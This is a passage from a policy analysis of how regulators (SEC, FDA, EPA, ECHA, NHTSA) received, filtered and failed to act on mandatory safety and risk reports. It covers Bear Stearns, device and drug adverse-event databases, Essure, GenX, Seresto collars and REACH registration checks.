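Bear Stearns did not have to file 17-H forms, so the unread forms do not explain why the SEC missed the danger there. The firm belonged to a voluntary programme for the largest investment banks, which gave the SEC more detailed information about each bank's whole corporate group. About 15 full-time staff with backgrounds in finance and economics covered seven firms under this and a similar programme.

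These staff noticed much of what was wrong. In a companion audit, also titled *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the inspector general found they had known that the bank's holdings of mortgage securities exceeded its internal limits, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers had at times lacked expertise in mortgages. The staff did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The inspector general did not try to establish whether this caused the collapse. Christopher Cox, then chairman of the SEC, blamed a sudden loss of confidence in a bank that appeared to have enough capital and cash. Bear Stearns did meet the programme's requirements on both, which may partly excuse the staff but may also mean the requirements were inadequate.

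Meanwhile, the Division of Corporation Finance was reviewing the bank's public annual report, focusing on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit).

| Date | Review of Bear Stearns' annual report for 2006 |
|---|---|
| February 13, 2007 | Bear Stearns files the report |
| September 27, 2007 | The SEC sends its first comment letter |
| October 12, 2007 | Original deadline for a reply |
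| January 31, 2008 | Bear Stearns replies, after several extensions |
| March 16, 2008 | JP Morgan announces its purchase of the failing bank |
| April 2, 2008 | The second SEC reviewer finishes reading the reply |

The reviewers had picked the right subject, but they caused one of the delays by leaving about five months between the first reviewer's work on the report and the second's. The auditors thought the figures on subprime investments in the bank's eventual reply could have helped investors and perhaps countered some of the rumours that led to the collapse.

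Corporation Finance also did not know what confidential information Trading and Markets held about the same bank, so its reviewers could not check the public report against that information. The Office of Inspector General recommended that the two divisions decide whether to share it, and both agreed. Corporation Finance rejected recommendations to set internal timetables for its reviews and to adopt a policy on when companies must give substantive answers.

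The SEC ended the voluntary programme the day after the audits came out. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* quotes Cox as saying the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work".

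## Safety reports on drugs and medical devices at the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA receives much shorter reports than the SEC, but far more of them. According to the FDA, it receives about 6 million a year across all its products, which is some 24,000 every working day. Until 2026 these reports went into seven separate databases, including the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) for drugs and the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database for medical devices.

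### Who has to report, and how fast

Manufacturers file most reports on medical devices because the law requires them to. In 2007 they filed 94% of the reports, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Doctors and patients can also report but generally do not have to.

For drugs, the reporting deadline depends on whether an event is serious, such as a death or hospital admission, and whether it is unexpected, meaning the drug's official documents do not already list it. The table below combines the Institute of Medicine's account of the device rules with the deadlines in Bernaus and Bournissen (2026), in *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*.

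| Product | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug on sale | Manufacturer | Serious and unexpected events | 15 days |
| Drug on sale | Manufacturer | Other events | In periodic reports |
| Drug in a trial | Company running the trial | Serious and unexpected events that the drug is suspected of causing | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening |
| Device | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated | 30 days |
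| Device | Manufacturer | Events that need urgent action to protect the public | 5 working days |
| Device | Hospital or nursing home | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |

The manufacturer of a drug on sale must report a serious, unexpected adverse event even if it sees no sign that the drug was responsible. A company testing a new drug must decide whether there is evidence that the drug caused the event before reporting one.

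### Finding a pattern by arithmetic

For drugs, the FDA relies partly on software that looks for unusual combinations of a drug and a side effect. The software usually calculates a disproportionality score, which compares how often a side effect appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs.

Take an invented database of 100,000 reports. Drug X accounts for 200 of them, and 10 of those mention liver failure. Among the other 99,800 reports, 998 mention liver failure. The simplest score, called the proportional reporting ratio, is

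(10 ÷ 200) ÷ (998 ÷ 99,800) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

Liver failure's share of reports is five times as high for drug X as for other drugs. Someone should review the 10 liver failure cases reported for drug X.

The simple score is unstable when the counts are small. A new drug with only 20 reports also scores 5 if just one of them is of liver failure. One common correction adds 0.5 to both the observed number of cases and the number expected if the drug were like the rest (1% of its reports). Drug X then scores (10 + 0.5) ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 4.2, while the new drug drops to (1 + 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) = 2.1.

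| Invented case | Reports on the drug | Liver failure | Simple score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 200 | 10 | 5 | 4.2 |
| New drug | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2.1 |
| New drug, with one patient's case filed three times | 22 | 3 | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| Drug X, after 800 extra reports of other events | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows the effect of duplicate reports. If a hospital, a patient and a manufacturer all report the same liver failure and nobody matches the three reports, that single case looks more alarming than drug X's ten.

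The fourth row matters more for over-reporting. Suppose the maker of drug X fears penalties and sends in 800 more reports, all about hospital stays that had nothing to do with the drug. Every liver failure report is still in the database, but the score falls from 5 to 1 and the software no longer flags the drug. Screening by computer spares staff from reading worthless reports, but those reports still enter the calculation and can keep the software from flagging a drug.

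Congress told the FDA in 2007 to conduct "bi-weekly screening" of its drug reports. According to the FDA's page listing possible signals, Congress dropped the fixed interval in 2016 but required the agency to publish its criteria for posting them. If a drug is listed there, the agency is investigating a risk and may conclude that the drug isn't the cause.

Device reports required more manual work. A contractor typed each one into the MAUDE database, and then an analyst, usually a nurse or an engineer, looked for signs of serious danger. The Institute of Medicine thought there were more reports than the system could handle, but it also described a shortage of expertise. The analysts had little experience with new technology, and they got no input from the colleagues who had reviewed the same device before it went on sale and knew it better. MAUDE was not connected to any of the device centre's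 other databases.

The reports were often incomplete. Half of those that manufacturers filed in 2007 lacked identifying details such as a model number, and 11% did not describe what had happened. Analysts could ask the sender for more information, but doctors and hospitals sometimes refused because they feared a lawsuit.

### The 2009 audit of device reports

In October 2009 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, published an audit of how the agency had handled device reports from 2003 to 2007. The number of reports per year roughly doubled over that period, from 72,866 to 150,210.

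In 2007, manufacturers missed the deadline for 31% of their urgent five-day reports, and hospitals and other facilities missed it for 39% of their reports of deaths and injuries. The FDA rarely did anything about late filers (Becker's Spine Review, *HHS Report Criticizes Oversight of Device Safety by FDA Device Center*). Researchers writing in the BMJ in 2025 found that about three in ten device reports still missed the 30-day deadline (Thompson, 2025, *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects*).

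The FDA was slow too. It assigned only 10% of malfunction reports to an analyst at all, as Shapiro (2010), in *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform*, points out. Of the malfunction reports that it did assign, analysts read fewer than a third within 30 days and fewer than half within 60. (The Institute of Medicine applies these last two figures to device reports in general, which would be worse, since those include deaths and injuries.)

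The audit found that from 2003 to 2006 analysts read fewer than 1% of five-day reports within five days of receipt, although these reports can concern explosions, burns or the deaths of children. In 2007 the share rose to 6%. Manufacturers sent only 54 five-day reports that year, about one a week, so analysts read roughly three of them in time. One person with a separate inbox could have read all 54. The total number of reports may explain why malfunction reports went unread, but it is a poor excuse for not reading the five-day reports in time. The FDA had asked companies to identify their most urgent reports but, it seems, had no reliable way of reading those first.

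The auditors concluded that the FDA did not use device reports "in a systematic manner" to detect and address dangers. They concluded this because the agency had not documented its follow-up, so some analysts may have acted on reports without recording it. Shapiro thinks the FDA was responsible for showing that they had. Either way, the FDA, like the SEC, had trouble learning from its choices, because its records did not link inspections to the reports that had prompted them.

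Congressional auditors had already found these problems in 1997. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* found that reports were increasing dramatically but that the FDA did not act systematically to resolve the problems in them, so the system failed to give early warning of defective devices. After the 2009 audit, the FDA promised a better device database by the end of 2010 that would record follow-up and make late reports easier to spot, according to FDAnews' *CDRH Working on MDR Protocol in Response to OIG Evaluation*, but it was still using its existing database, MAUDE, in March 2026.

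### Whether to stop collecting malfunction reports

Shapiro, a lawyer, argued that the FDA should stop requiring malfunction reports. These were the largest group of reports, and companies found them hard to judge because they had to predict whether a fault would be likely to hurt someone if it happened again. FDA inspectors also spent time looking for malfunctions that companies had failed to report. When they found one, the company had to file a report, which very likely nobody read.

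He is right that this was a waste. But malfunction reports are the only ones that can arrive before a device has injured anyone, and analysts were reading so few of them that abolishing the duty to file them would have freed little of the analysts' time. Most of the savings would have gone to manufacturers. A more modest reform would have kept the duty for new or high-risk devices, where analysts learn the most from an unfamiliar fault.

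Governments setting up incident reporting for AI face a similar choice. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend starting mandatory reporting with narrowly defined, severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reporting. The FDA's experience suggests that voluntary reports may remain a small share of the total. Only 5.6% of device reports in 2004 were voluntary, eleven years after the agency set up a programme to encourage them.

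The FDA did better where it recruited people to report. In 2002 it started MedSun, a network that grew to 350 hospitals and other facilities with trained staff who report device problems electronically, including near misses. In 2007, 252 of the 350 sent at least one report, compared with only 267 of the thousands of facilities outside the network. MedSun's members may have cared more about safety to begin with, but the difference is very large, and the Institute of Medicine also credits the network with better reports.

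### Millions of reports outside the public database

The FDA also tried to reduce the volume of reports through alternative summary reporting, which let manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems, using standard codes, instead of a separate report on each case. This made sense for an overloaded agency because an analyst learns little from another report of a familiar fault, while a sudden rise in the number of such faults is useful to know about and easy to see in a summary. In 2006 the FDA listed the scheme among the measures that would streamline its data collection.

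However, the summaries did not go into the public part of MAUDE, so millions of device reports stayed out of public view until 2019. That year, after journalists had drawn attention to the practice, the FDA ended the scheme and released the reports. Before then, a surgeon who looked up a device could have found a few dozen injuries and concluded that it was safe, without knowing that the manufacturer had reported many more to the FDA.

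The FDA could have condensed the reports and still published the summaries from the start. Instead, the scheme shifted all responsibility for noticing trends onto the agency's staff, who were already struggling to triage reports. The summaries may not even have helped the staff. The Institute of Medicine thought the summaries might no longer be useful and were hindering an overloaded system.

### Essure

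Essure was a small metal coil that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes as permanent contraception. Women who had it reported pain, bleeding and coils that had moved or pierced an organ.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2002 | The FDA approves Essure |
| From about 2013 | Women with the implant organise online, and reports to the FDA rise sharply |
| September 2015 | The FDA asks a panel of outside experts to consider the complaints |
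| February 2016 | The FDA orders the manufacturer, Bayer, to carry out a new study |
| November 2016 | Essure's label gets the FDA's strongest type of warning |
| April 2018 | The FDA limits sales to doctors who go through the risks with each patient |
| December 2018 | Bayer stops selling Essure in the United States |

By the time the panel met, the FDA had received thousands of reports and knew what they were about. If there was a failure in these later years, it was therefore at the last step, acting on the reports. The limits on sales came more than two years after the panel met.

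The FDA could not have determined from the reports how dangerous the device was, though. Women whose implants cause no trouble do not write to the agency, and a campaign can increase the number of reports without any change in the device. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* examined 4,994 reports in MAUDE from 2018. Almost all (98.7%) described an injury, and ten mentioned a death. Manufacturers had submitted about 90% of the reports. Some reports lacked the date of the event or the problem with the device, so even a careful reader could not have put them all in chronological order.

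To measure the risk, the FDA needed a comparison with women who had chosen surgery instead, and it ordered Bayer to make that comparison in 2016. It could have ordered the study earlier, on much weaker evidence, because a reason for suspicion is enough to justify a study.

### What more reading could not fix

The best defence supporters offer for the whole system is that spontaneous reports, which people send in when they happen to notice harm, are a source of hypotheses for other studies to test. FDA says the reports have limitations but can reveal patterns or clusters that point to unknown risks. On this view, it is fairer to judge the agency by whether it notices important clusters than by the share of reports it reads.

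The defence is partly right, because a patient's illness can be reported only if someone connects it with a device. A patient who falls ill months after an operation may see a different doctor, who has no reason to think of the device. Doctors who implant devices in their own offices have no legal duty to report. Reading the reports more thoroughly would not reveal the cases that go unreported. The FDA also could not calculate a rate of harm from the reports it had, since it generally lacked reliable figures on how many of each device were in use.

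In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to search existing health records for signs of harm from drugs instead of waiting for reports, and to cover 100 million people by July 2012. These records include patients who were not harmed, so the agency can use them to compare rates of harm. The resulting system, Sentinel, suits questions the agency can specify in advance, but unexpected problems are still likely to appear first in individual reports.

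But the defence does not cover the 54 urgent reports of 2007. A system for raising hypotheses still needs a person who raises them.

### Asking drug companies to filter their own reports

In 2010 the FDA told companies to filter their safety reports from drug trials before sending them, which makes drug trials a good test of this obvious remedy for filter failure.

The company that runs a trial, known as the sponsor, must send urgent reports of suspected side effects to the FDA and to every doctor testing the drug. Before 2010, sponsors often reported any serious medical event, including deaths from cancer among cancer patients and strokes that elderly patients might have had anyway. Some sponsors even reported the events that the trial was designed to count. It is usually impossible to tell from one such case whether the drug played any part.

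FDA (2010) tried to reduce the number of reports that added nothing to what was known about a drug, and to speed up its own review of the critical ones. Under the rule, which took effect in March 2011, a sponsor should report an event only if there is evidence that the drug caused it. The rule gives three examples of sufficient evidence:

- a single case of something rare that drugs are well known to cause, such as severe liver injury
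- one or more cases of something that is rare in the people taking the drug, such as a torn tendon
- a comparison showing that an event is more common among patients on the drug than among others

The sponsor makes this judgement itself, even if the doctor who treated the patient disagrees.

The third kind of evidence takes the most work. Suppose 1,000 elderly patients take a new drug and 1,000 take a placebo. One heart attack in the drug group is no evidence that the drug causes heart attacks. Thirty, compared with 15 in the placebo group, would justify an urgent report, though no single one of them would. But many trials conceal which patients are taking the drug so that expectations do not distort the results, and the people running the trial cannot compare the groups without breaking that concealment.

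The drug company Eli Lilly solved this by giving the job to a small committee of people at least two management levels away from the trial. In four years Lilly made 45 assessments of 15 drugs, and 24 of those assessments pointed to a suspected side effect. The company presented its results at a meeting documented in CTTI's *IND Safety Advancement Project Expert Meeting* (2015). (CTTI is a partnership of regulators, companies, researchers and patient groups. An IND, or "investigational new drug", application covers drugs in trials.)

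### What the audit found

*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow and colleagues, 2016), a study by FDA officials, examined whether the rule had worked. The agency's office for cancer and blood diseases received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and the number per drug application rose slightly after the rule.

They also took a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged 22 of them (14%) informative. According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), 54% of the sample described side effects that the sponsor's own documents already listed. Only 38 reports met all three criteria (serious, unexpected and suspected to be due to the drug), and 16 of those described events that doctors would have anticipated in such patients.

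With a sample of 160, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 20%. If 14% is right and the number of reports stayed near its earlier average, the office received around 2,400 useful reports a year and 15,000 others. The audit covered only cancer and blood diseases, where patients are often very ill and bad events are common, so other offices may have had fewer useless reports. It also has no matching sample from before 2010, so report quality may have improved from an even lower level, although the count gives no sign that sponsors were holding many reports back.

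The audit measured what sponsors sent but did not establish how many real dangers staff missed as a result. Jarow and colleagues say that useless reports "can compromise detection of valid safety signals". At a 2017 conference, Meredith Chuk, a medical officer in the same office, called this the biggest problem with the volume of reports, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*.

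Doctors had the same problem, since sponsors sent them the reports too. At Tennessee Oncology, a cancer clinic, the doctors in charge of trials each received more than 4,000 reports in 2014, or about 16 every working day. Jeffrey Infante, who presented these figures at the CTTI meeting, said that in ten years no such report had changed how he treated a patient, except for letters warning doctors directly and changes to a trial's protocol.

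CTTI also surveyed staff at trial sites, and 68% of doctors said that the doctor in charge reviewed every report, but only 49% of other staff agreed. In 13 longer interviews with site staff, all but one person said that these doctors signed the reports, typically without reading them. The signature was the only evidence of reading that a sponsor or inspector would normally see.

### Why sponsors kept over-reporting

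Sponsors could have saved work by filtering cases, but they were more concerned that an FDA inspector would decide they should have reported a case they had held back. One summary from the CTTI meeting reads, "No one wants to be cited for 'hiding' events." Sponsors also worried about being sued. Banks in Takáts's model over-report for much the same reason.

The FDA could in principle cite a sponsor for sending too many reports, and some companies said this worried them. But it is much more embarrassing for a company if an inspector finds that it did not disclose harm to a patient than if the inspector finds an unnecessary report.

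Foreign rules also discouraged companies from filtering their reports, because regulators elsewhere expected a report if either the doctor or the sponsor suspected the drug. A company that filtered for the FDA therefore had to run two systems. Some sponsors were reluctant to overrule a doctor who had seen the patient. Others did not know how large a difference between two groups of patients had to be before they should report it. The safety departments that handled trials also handled drugs on sale, for which the law requires a report whether or not the drug seems responsible. Staff who had spent years following that rule found it hard to follow the opposite rule for trials.

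Merck cut the number of reports it sent to the FDA and to American doctors by more than 90% within six weeks, and Lilly cut its number by 50 to 80%. Of the 14 large companies that CTTI surveyed, 12 had seen a reduction, while none of the six smaller ones had.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the FDA's count, which did not fall. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Merck's change was still recent in July 2015 and the FDA's count ended in 2014. The companies also reported their own figures, which covered all diseases, and those that took part may have been unusually interested in the problem. Smaller firms that changed nothing could have offset some of the cuts.

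To filter its reports, Merck made sure it had enough qualified doctors to review cases, trained them intensively in what counts as evidence and had them write down their reasons. It built the absorptive capacity that the rule assumed every sponsor had. A small firm with one drug may find it much cheaper to forward everything.

Filtering can also hide a new side effect. Merck's reviewers classed cases with too little information as unrelated to the drug. This removes a lot of noise, but the first case of a new side effect may well have too little information, and the FDA would then depend on the company to notice later cases. Nobody at the CTTI meeting presented a check on what the filters had removed. An agency that delegates filtering could ask for a random sample of the discarded cases, which would take far less time to read than 15,000 useless reports.

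### New guidance and a single database

The FDA continued to issue guidance on the rule. It published a new draft in June 2021 and finalised it in December 2025, 15 years after the rule itself (FDA, 2025). The final version revises the recommended approaches to comparing groups of patients, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation. It also spells out what should not trigger an urgent report, in order to reduce over-reporting (summarised in RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities*, 2025). Clearer thresholds should help companies that were unsure what to report, but they do less for a company that understands the threshold and still fears inspectors, or one whose foreign regulators expect more.

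In 2025 the FDA announced that it would speed up publication of drug reports, which it had been releasing quarterly. On March 11, 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaced FAERS and the databases for vaccines and animal products. MAUDE and the remaining databases were due to follow by the end of May. The old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years. Drug companies must use a standard electronic format for their reports from October 1, 2026.

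AEMS mainly helps with the second of the five steps, storing reports in searchable form. Staff can search for a problem across drugs, vaccines and devices in one place. Outsiders stand to gain even more, especially on devices. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), MAUDE's public records covered only the past decade and users could not sort or chart them, whereas AEMS goes back to 1986 and draws graphs automatically. AEMS also uses AI to redact and digitise reports, but its launch did not change what companies have to report.

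Morgan Lewis advises manufacturers to watch how their products appear in AEMS, because patients' groups and plaintiffs' lawyers can now search for patterns almost as soon as reports arrive. Some of them will find real dangers before the FDA does, as the women with Essure arguably did, but others will mistake a rise in reports for a rise in harm. If their findings make the news, more people will report the same side effect, and the drug's disproportionality score will rise whether or not the drug causes it.

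## Chemical hazard notices at environmental agencies in the United States and Europe

The EPA receives very few chemical hazard notices compared with the FDA's millions of safety reports. From 2022 to 2024, it received an average of 552 notices a year under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, or roughly two every working day, from about 35 companies a year. Even so, the agency fell more than 3,000 notices behind.

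### What companies must report

Section 8(e) covers anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk, they must tell EPA immediately, unless they know EPA already has the information. In practice, EPA gives them 30 days. Companies send section 8(e) notices only when they obtain such information, whereas factories report emissions to EPA's Toxics Release Inventory every year.

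The threshold for filing a notice is deliberately low because notices are meant as an early warning. A company doesn't need proof, and the more serious the effect, the less evidence it needs that anyone is exposed. Tumours or birth defects in laboratory animals are enough. A notice may therefore be a full laboratory study or a short memo about a chemical that nobody has sold yet, and some notices contain too little information to use in a risk assessment.

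EPA's initial screening of a notice does not take account of other toxicity data on the same chemical or of how many people come into contact with it. *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, EPA's justification of the paperwork to the White House budget office, estimates that the agency spends 3,963 hours a year on the notices, or about seven hours each. This equals the work of about two full-time employees and includes answering companies' questions, entering data and posting notices online. Companies spend about 50 hours on each notice.

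A notice about one chemical can also help regulators assess others. EPA often has to assess a new chemical that nobody has tested, so its scientists look at test results for chemicals with a similar structure. If they can't find a notice about one of those chemicals, they may underestimate the danger of the new one.

### Capped penalties for overdue notices

By 1991, enforcement cases had convinced EPA that some companies were keeping reportable studies in their files. A company that found tumours in rats might weigh them against other evidence, decide that the chemical was probably safe and report nothing. EPA thought the company should have reported the tumours before weighing the other evidence. Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that heavy penalties discouraged them from searching their old files for studies they should have reported.

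Under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that signed up would search its files and pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other overdue study, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA would not penalise it further for reporting those studies late. In April, EPA (1991) clarified that if a company broke the rule again, everything it had submitted would count as only one prior violation.

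The programme ended in 1996, after 123 companies had joined. According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2014), an earlier version of the budget office document, it brought in about 10,500 notices. EPA received about 8,750 others between January 1977 and November 2013, or 237 a year. At that rate, the programme brought in 44 years' worth of notices. Before the programme, EPA had run its early warning system for 14 years without knowing how many notices companies had withheld.

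Some of the 10,500 notices may have been defensive filings. A company that submitted only animal studies reached the $1 million cap with its 167th study and paid nothing for any after that. If it withheld a study that EPA later decided was reportable, it faced the full penalty. Once it had reached the cap, it therefore had good reason to submit anything doubtful, like the banks in Takáts's model. But companies averaged 85 notices each, so the cap probably affected only the largest filers.

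### What EPA did with 10,500 notices

EPA sorted notices by how toxic the chemical appeared to be and published the ranking, with summaries of the studies, as *TSCA section 8(e) Triage and abstracts* (1994), which it produced with a contractor. The ranking was a sensible first step, but the agency had little capacity to follow up.

GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) found that EPA was reviewing about 100 existing chemicals a year, at around 100 staff hours each. EPA had reviewed 1,200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began checking new ones in 1979. If the 10,500 notices concerned only 1,000 different chemicals, reviewing them all at that rate would have taken ten years, even if EPA had reviewed no others.

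Reading notices faster might not have changed much, because EPA had restricted only nine chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act in almost 18 years. GAO blamed this largely on the law, which required substantial evidence that the benefits of a restriction outweighed its costs. EPA had spent years on a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products and had considerable evidence of serious harm, but a court rejected the rule in 1991. The agency also generally preferred to deal with chemicals under other laws, such as the Clean Air Act.

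It is therefore hard to say how much the overdue notices achieved. EPA says many companies told it they had warned workers, changed labels or stopped production because of their findings.

### GenX

Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent EPA 16 notices about GenX, a chemical it had introduced to replace one that causes thyroid disease and cancer. GenX caused many of the same problems in laboratory tests. EPA put the notices on ChemView, its public database, where reporters found them in 2016. EPA had taken no action and appeared to be unaware of the studies, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021).

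In October 2021, EPA concluded that GenX was very toxic, based largely on DuPont's notices. By then the chemical had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. The notices were public for part of this time, but that helped only once someone outside the agency looked for them.

### The gap from 2019 to 2021

| Date | Section 8(e) notices |
|---|---|
| 2017 | EPA posts 481 on ChemView |
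| 2018 | EPA posts 569 |
| January 2019 to October 2021 | EPA posts one and, according to its staff, receives at least 1,240 |
| January to November 2022 | EPA posts 3,900, including more than 3,300 from 2019 to 2021 |
| October 2025 | EPA announces that it has reviewed a backlog of more than 3,000 |

The Intercept's main sources were two EPA scientists who remained anonymous because they feared retaliation. They said the notices from 2019 onwards were in an internal database that was hard to search, rather than in the databases that risk assessors used most, so little or none of the information had reached the agency's chemical assessments. One described the notices as going into "a black hole" and said, "We don't look at them."

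EPA denied this. It told The Intercept that staff promptly reviewed all notices and routinely used them in risk assessments, though it conceded that the internal database could be "cumbersome".

In 2022, EPA explained that it had stopped publishing the notices because it lacked resources. The only employee who posted them, by hand, had retired in December 2018. Colleagues who might have taken over were busy publishing information about new chemicals, as the head of the agency had promised a senator. The Intercept reported that some of them had moved to an online tool that let companies track their applications, known inside EPA as the "pizza tracker". EPA acknowledged giving that work priority but denied moving money from one task to the other. An environmental lawyer suspected that the chemical industry had lobbied for the change, but The Intercept reported no direct evidence of this.

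Anyone could still ask EPA's document centre for a notice, but they had to know it existed. EPA resumed posting after The Intercept's report and a complaint from PEER, a group that represents whistleblowers in public agencies. It then published 3,300 notices from the gap in posting, far more than the 1,240 its staff had counted. The larger figure may include follow-up documents, but EPA did not explain the difference.

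Publishing the notices did not mean that staff had read them. When EPA (2025) announced the end of the backlog, it said the backlog had grown over the previous four years, which included the new effort to publish everything. This supports the two scientists' account more than EPA's earlier denial, although EPA credited the Trump administration with the improvement and had a political reason to make the old backlog look bad.

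The team that cleared the backlog marked 920 notices, about 30%, as high interest. FDA officials judged only 14% of their sample of urgent drug trial reports informative. The two agencies used different tests, but section 8(e) notices do not seem to be mostly noise, so more useful information is lost when they go unread. About 65 people across EPA now receive alerts, and software sends weekly emails to staff whose work a new notice may affect.

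In its latest document for the budget office, written no more than a few months after the announcement, EPA says that it reviews all incoming notices "shortly after receipt". The 2014 version contains the same phrase. This could be true if "review" means a quick initial look and the backlog consisted of notices awaiting a more thorough one. Otherwise the agency was describing how its procedure was supposed to work.

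### 100,000 reports about a flea collar

Pesticides come under a separate law, which requires manufacturers to keep reporting harm to EPA after a product goes on sale. In 2012 EPA approved Seresto, a collar for cats and dogs that releases two pesticides to control fleas and ticks. By the end of 2022 the agency had received more than 100,000 incident reports about the collar, including over 2,500 reports of pet deaths. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Determine Whether Seresto Pet Collars Pose an Unreasonable Risk* (2024) found that the agency still could not assure the public that the collar was safe for pets.

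Manufacturers have to report harm to pets only as quarterly totals by severity, and they assign the severity categories themselves. EPA staff type the totals into the Incident Data System, which does not record the animal's species, its symptoms or how it was exposed, so even a vet with unlimited time could have learned little from it. EPA had noted in 2007 that the system often lacked details of what had happened, and the inspector general listed five later documents with similar findings.

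In April 2021, after news reports about the deaths, EPA told the manufacturer to provide sales figures and more detail on each incident. It then reviewed 1,400 deaths reported from 2016 to 2020, with help from FDA scientists. In many cases it could not determine the cause because critical details were missing. The only deaths it classed as probably or definitely due to the collar involved strangulation or physical injury, and the rate of reported deaths was similar to that of other pet products. The evidence against the collar was stronger for some sick animals, whose symptoms eased when the owner removed it or returned when the owner put it back on.

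An earlier review in 2016 had concluded that the collar "probably or possibly" caused 45% of the reported deaths. This does not directly contradict the later finding, because "possibly" is a much weaker test. But neither result could settle whether the collar was too harmful, because EPA had no fixed standard for how much harm to pets was acceptable.

Canada had a standard, and it refused to approve the collar because there was more than one incident for every 10,000 collars sold. By that measure, 100,000 incidents would have been too many unless Americans had bought at least a billion collars. The measure is crude because it counts mild rashes, as well as illnesses the collar did not cause. But it requires only the totals EPA already had and the sales figures the agency could demand. Better data would have helped EPA understand the deaths, but the agency could have decided sooner if it had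 first settled what would count as unacceptable.

EPA also lacked people who could interpret the reports. Its pesticide office had committed to assessing the risks to pets from both ingredients, but managers and scientists there said they didn't have the expertise or resources to do it. The office had a division for human health and another for wildlife and the environment, but none for pets. Its staff had shrunk from about 808 in 2005 to 575 in 2022.

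In July 2023, EPA allowed sales of Seresto pet collars to continue for five years, with new warnings on the label and more detailed reporting. It considered its review equivalent to the missing risk assessment. The inspector general disagreed, because EPA had not said explicitly whether the risk to pets was unreasonable and had not invited public comment. In August 2024, Investigate Midwest's *A federal watchdog told the EPA to determine whether Seresto pet collars were safe* reported that the agency had still not made that determination. EPA would prefer to transfer responsibility for such products to the FDA, which already regulates the flea treatments that pets swallow.

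### Registration files in Europe

The European Union makes companies supply safety data before they can sell a chemical. Under REACH, its main chemicals law since 2007, anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Registrations for larger quantities must include more test results.

ECHA first checks that a company's registration file is complete. REACH bars ECHA from assessing the quality or adequacy of the data in this check, so it mainly establishes that the company has filled in every required part. A company can give a reason for skipping a test, such as the results for a similar chemical, and the file may pass even if the reason is poor. Once the file passes, the company gets a registration number and can sell the substance.

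In a second procedure, the compliance check, ECHA examines whether a file's contents meet the law's requirements, and it can order missing tests. REACH originally required the agency to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band. A company whose file had no obvious faults could therefore expect that nobody would examine it closely.

Two German government bodies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the Environment Agency, examined files on substances made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. They checked whether the files contained required information, such as data on genetic damage, harm to unborn children and how the substance breaks down in the environment. In the first results, published in 2015, they could not judge many entries because companies had submitted arguments instead of the standard tests. After examining more of those arguments, they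 reported in 2018 that about a third of the files failed at least one requirement.

A missing test does not mean that a chemical is dangerous, and ECHA had already found faults in many of the files it chose to check. But companies had to register most of these high-volume substances by 2010, so many had been on sale for years with valid registration numbers and inadequate files. In practice, a company that had filed was treated as compliant until someone read its file. EPA had found a similar problem in the 1990s with companies that had filed nothing.

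In 2020, the EU raised the minimum share of registration files that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach it for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year, and has until the end of 2027 for the rest. If 333 of 1,000 files are defective and ECHA chooses at random, checking 5% would find about 17 of the defective files, while checking 20% would find about 67. ECHA can do better by choosing files that look suspicious or concern widely used substances. However, it can meet the minimum before the defects are corrected, because a company may need several years to carry out the tests that a check shows to be missing.

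## Vehicle defect data that the US road safety agency did not understand

In 2007, two employees of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) read a state trooper's report on a fatal crash of a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt in Wisconsin. The trooper thought the airbags had failed to open because the ignition switch had slipped out of position. Neither employee noted this, and General Motors (GM) did not recall the car until February 2014. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General of how NHTSA finds defects. NHTSA staff had read the trooper's report, whereas warnings at the SEC, the FDA and EPA often went unheeded because nobody had read them.

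### Early warning reports

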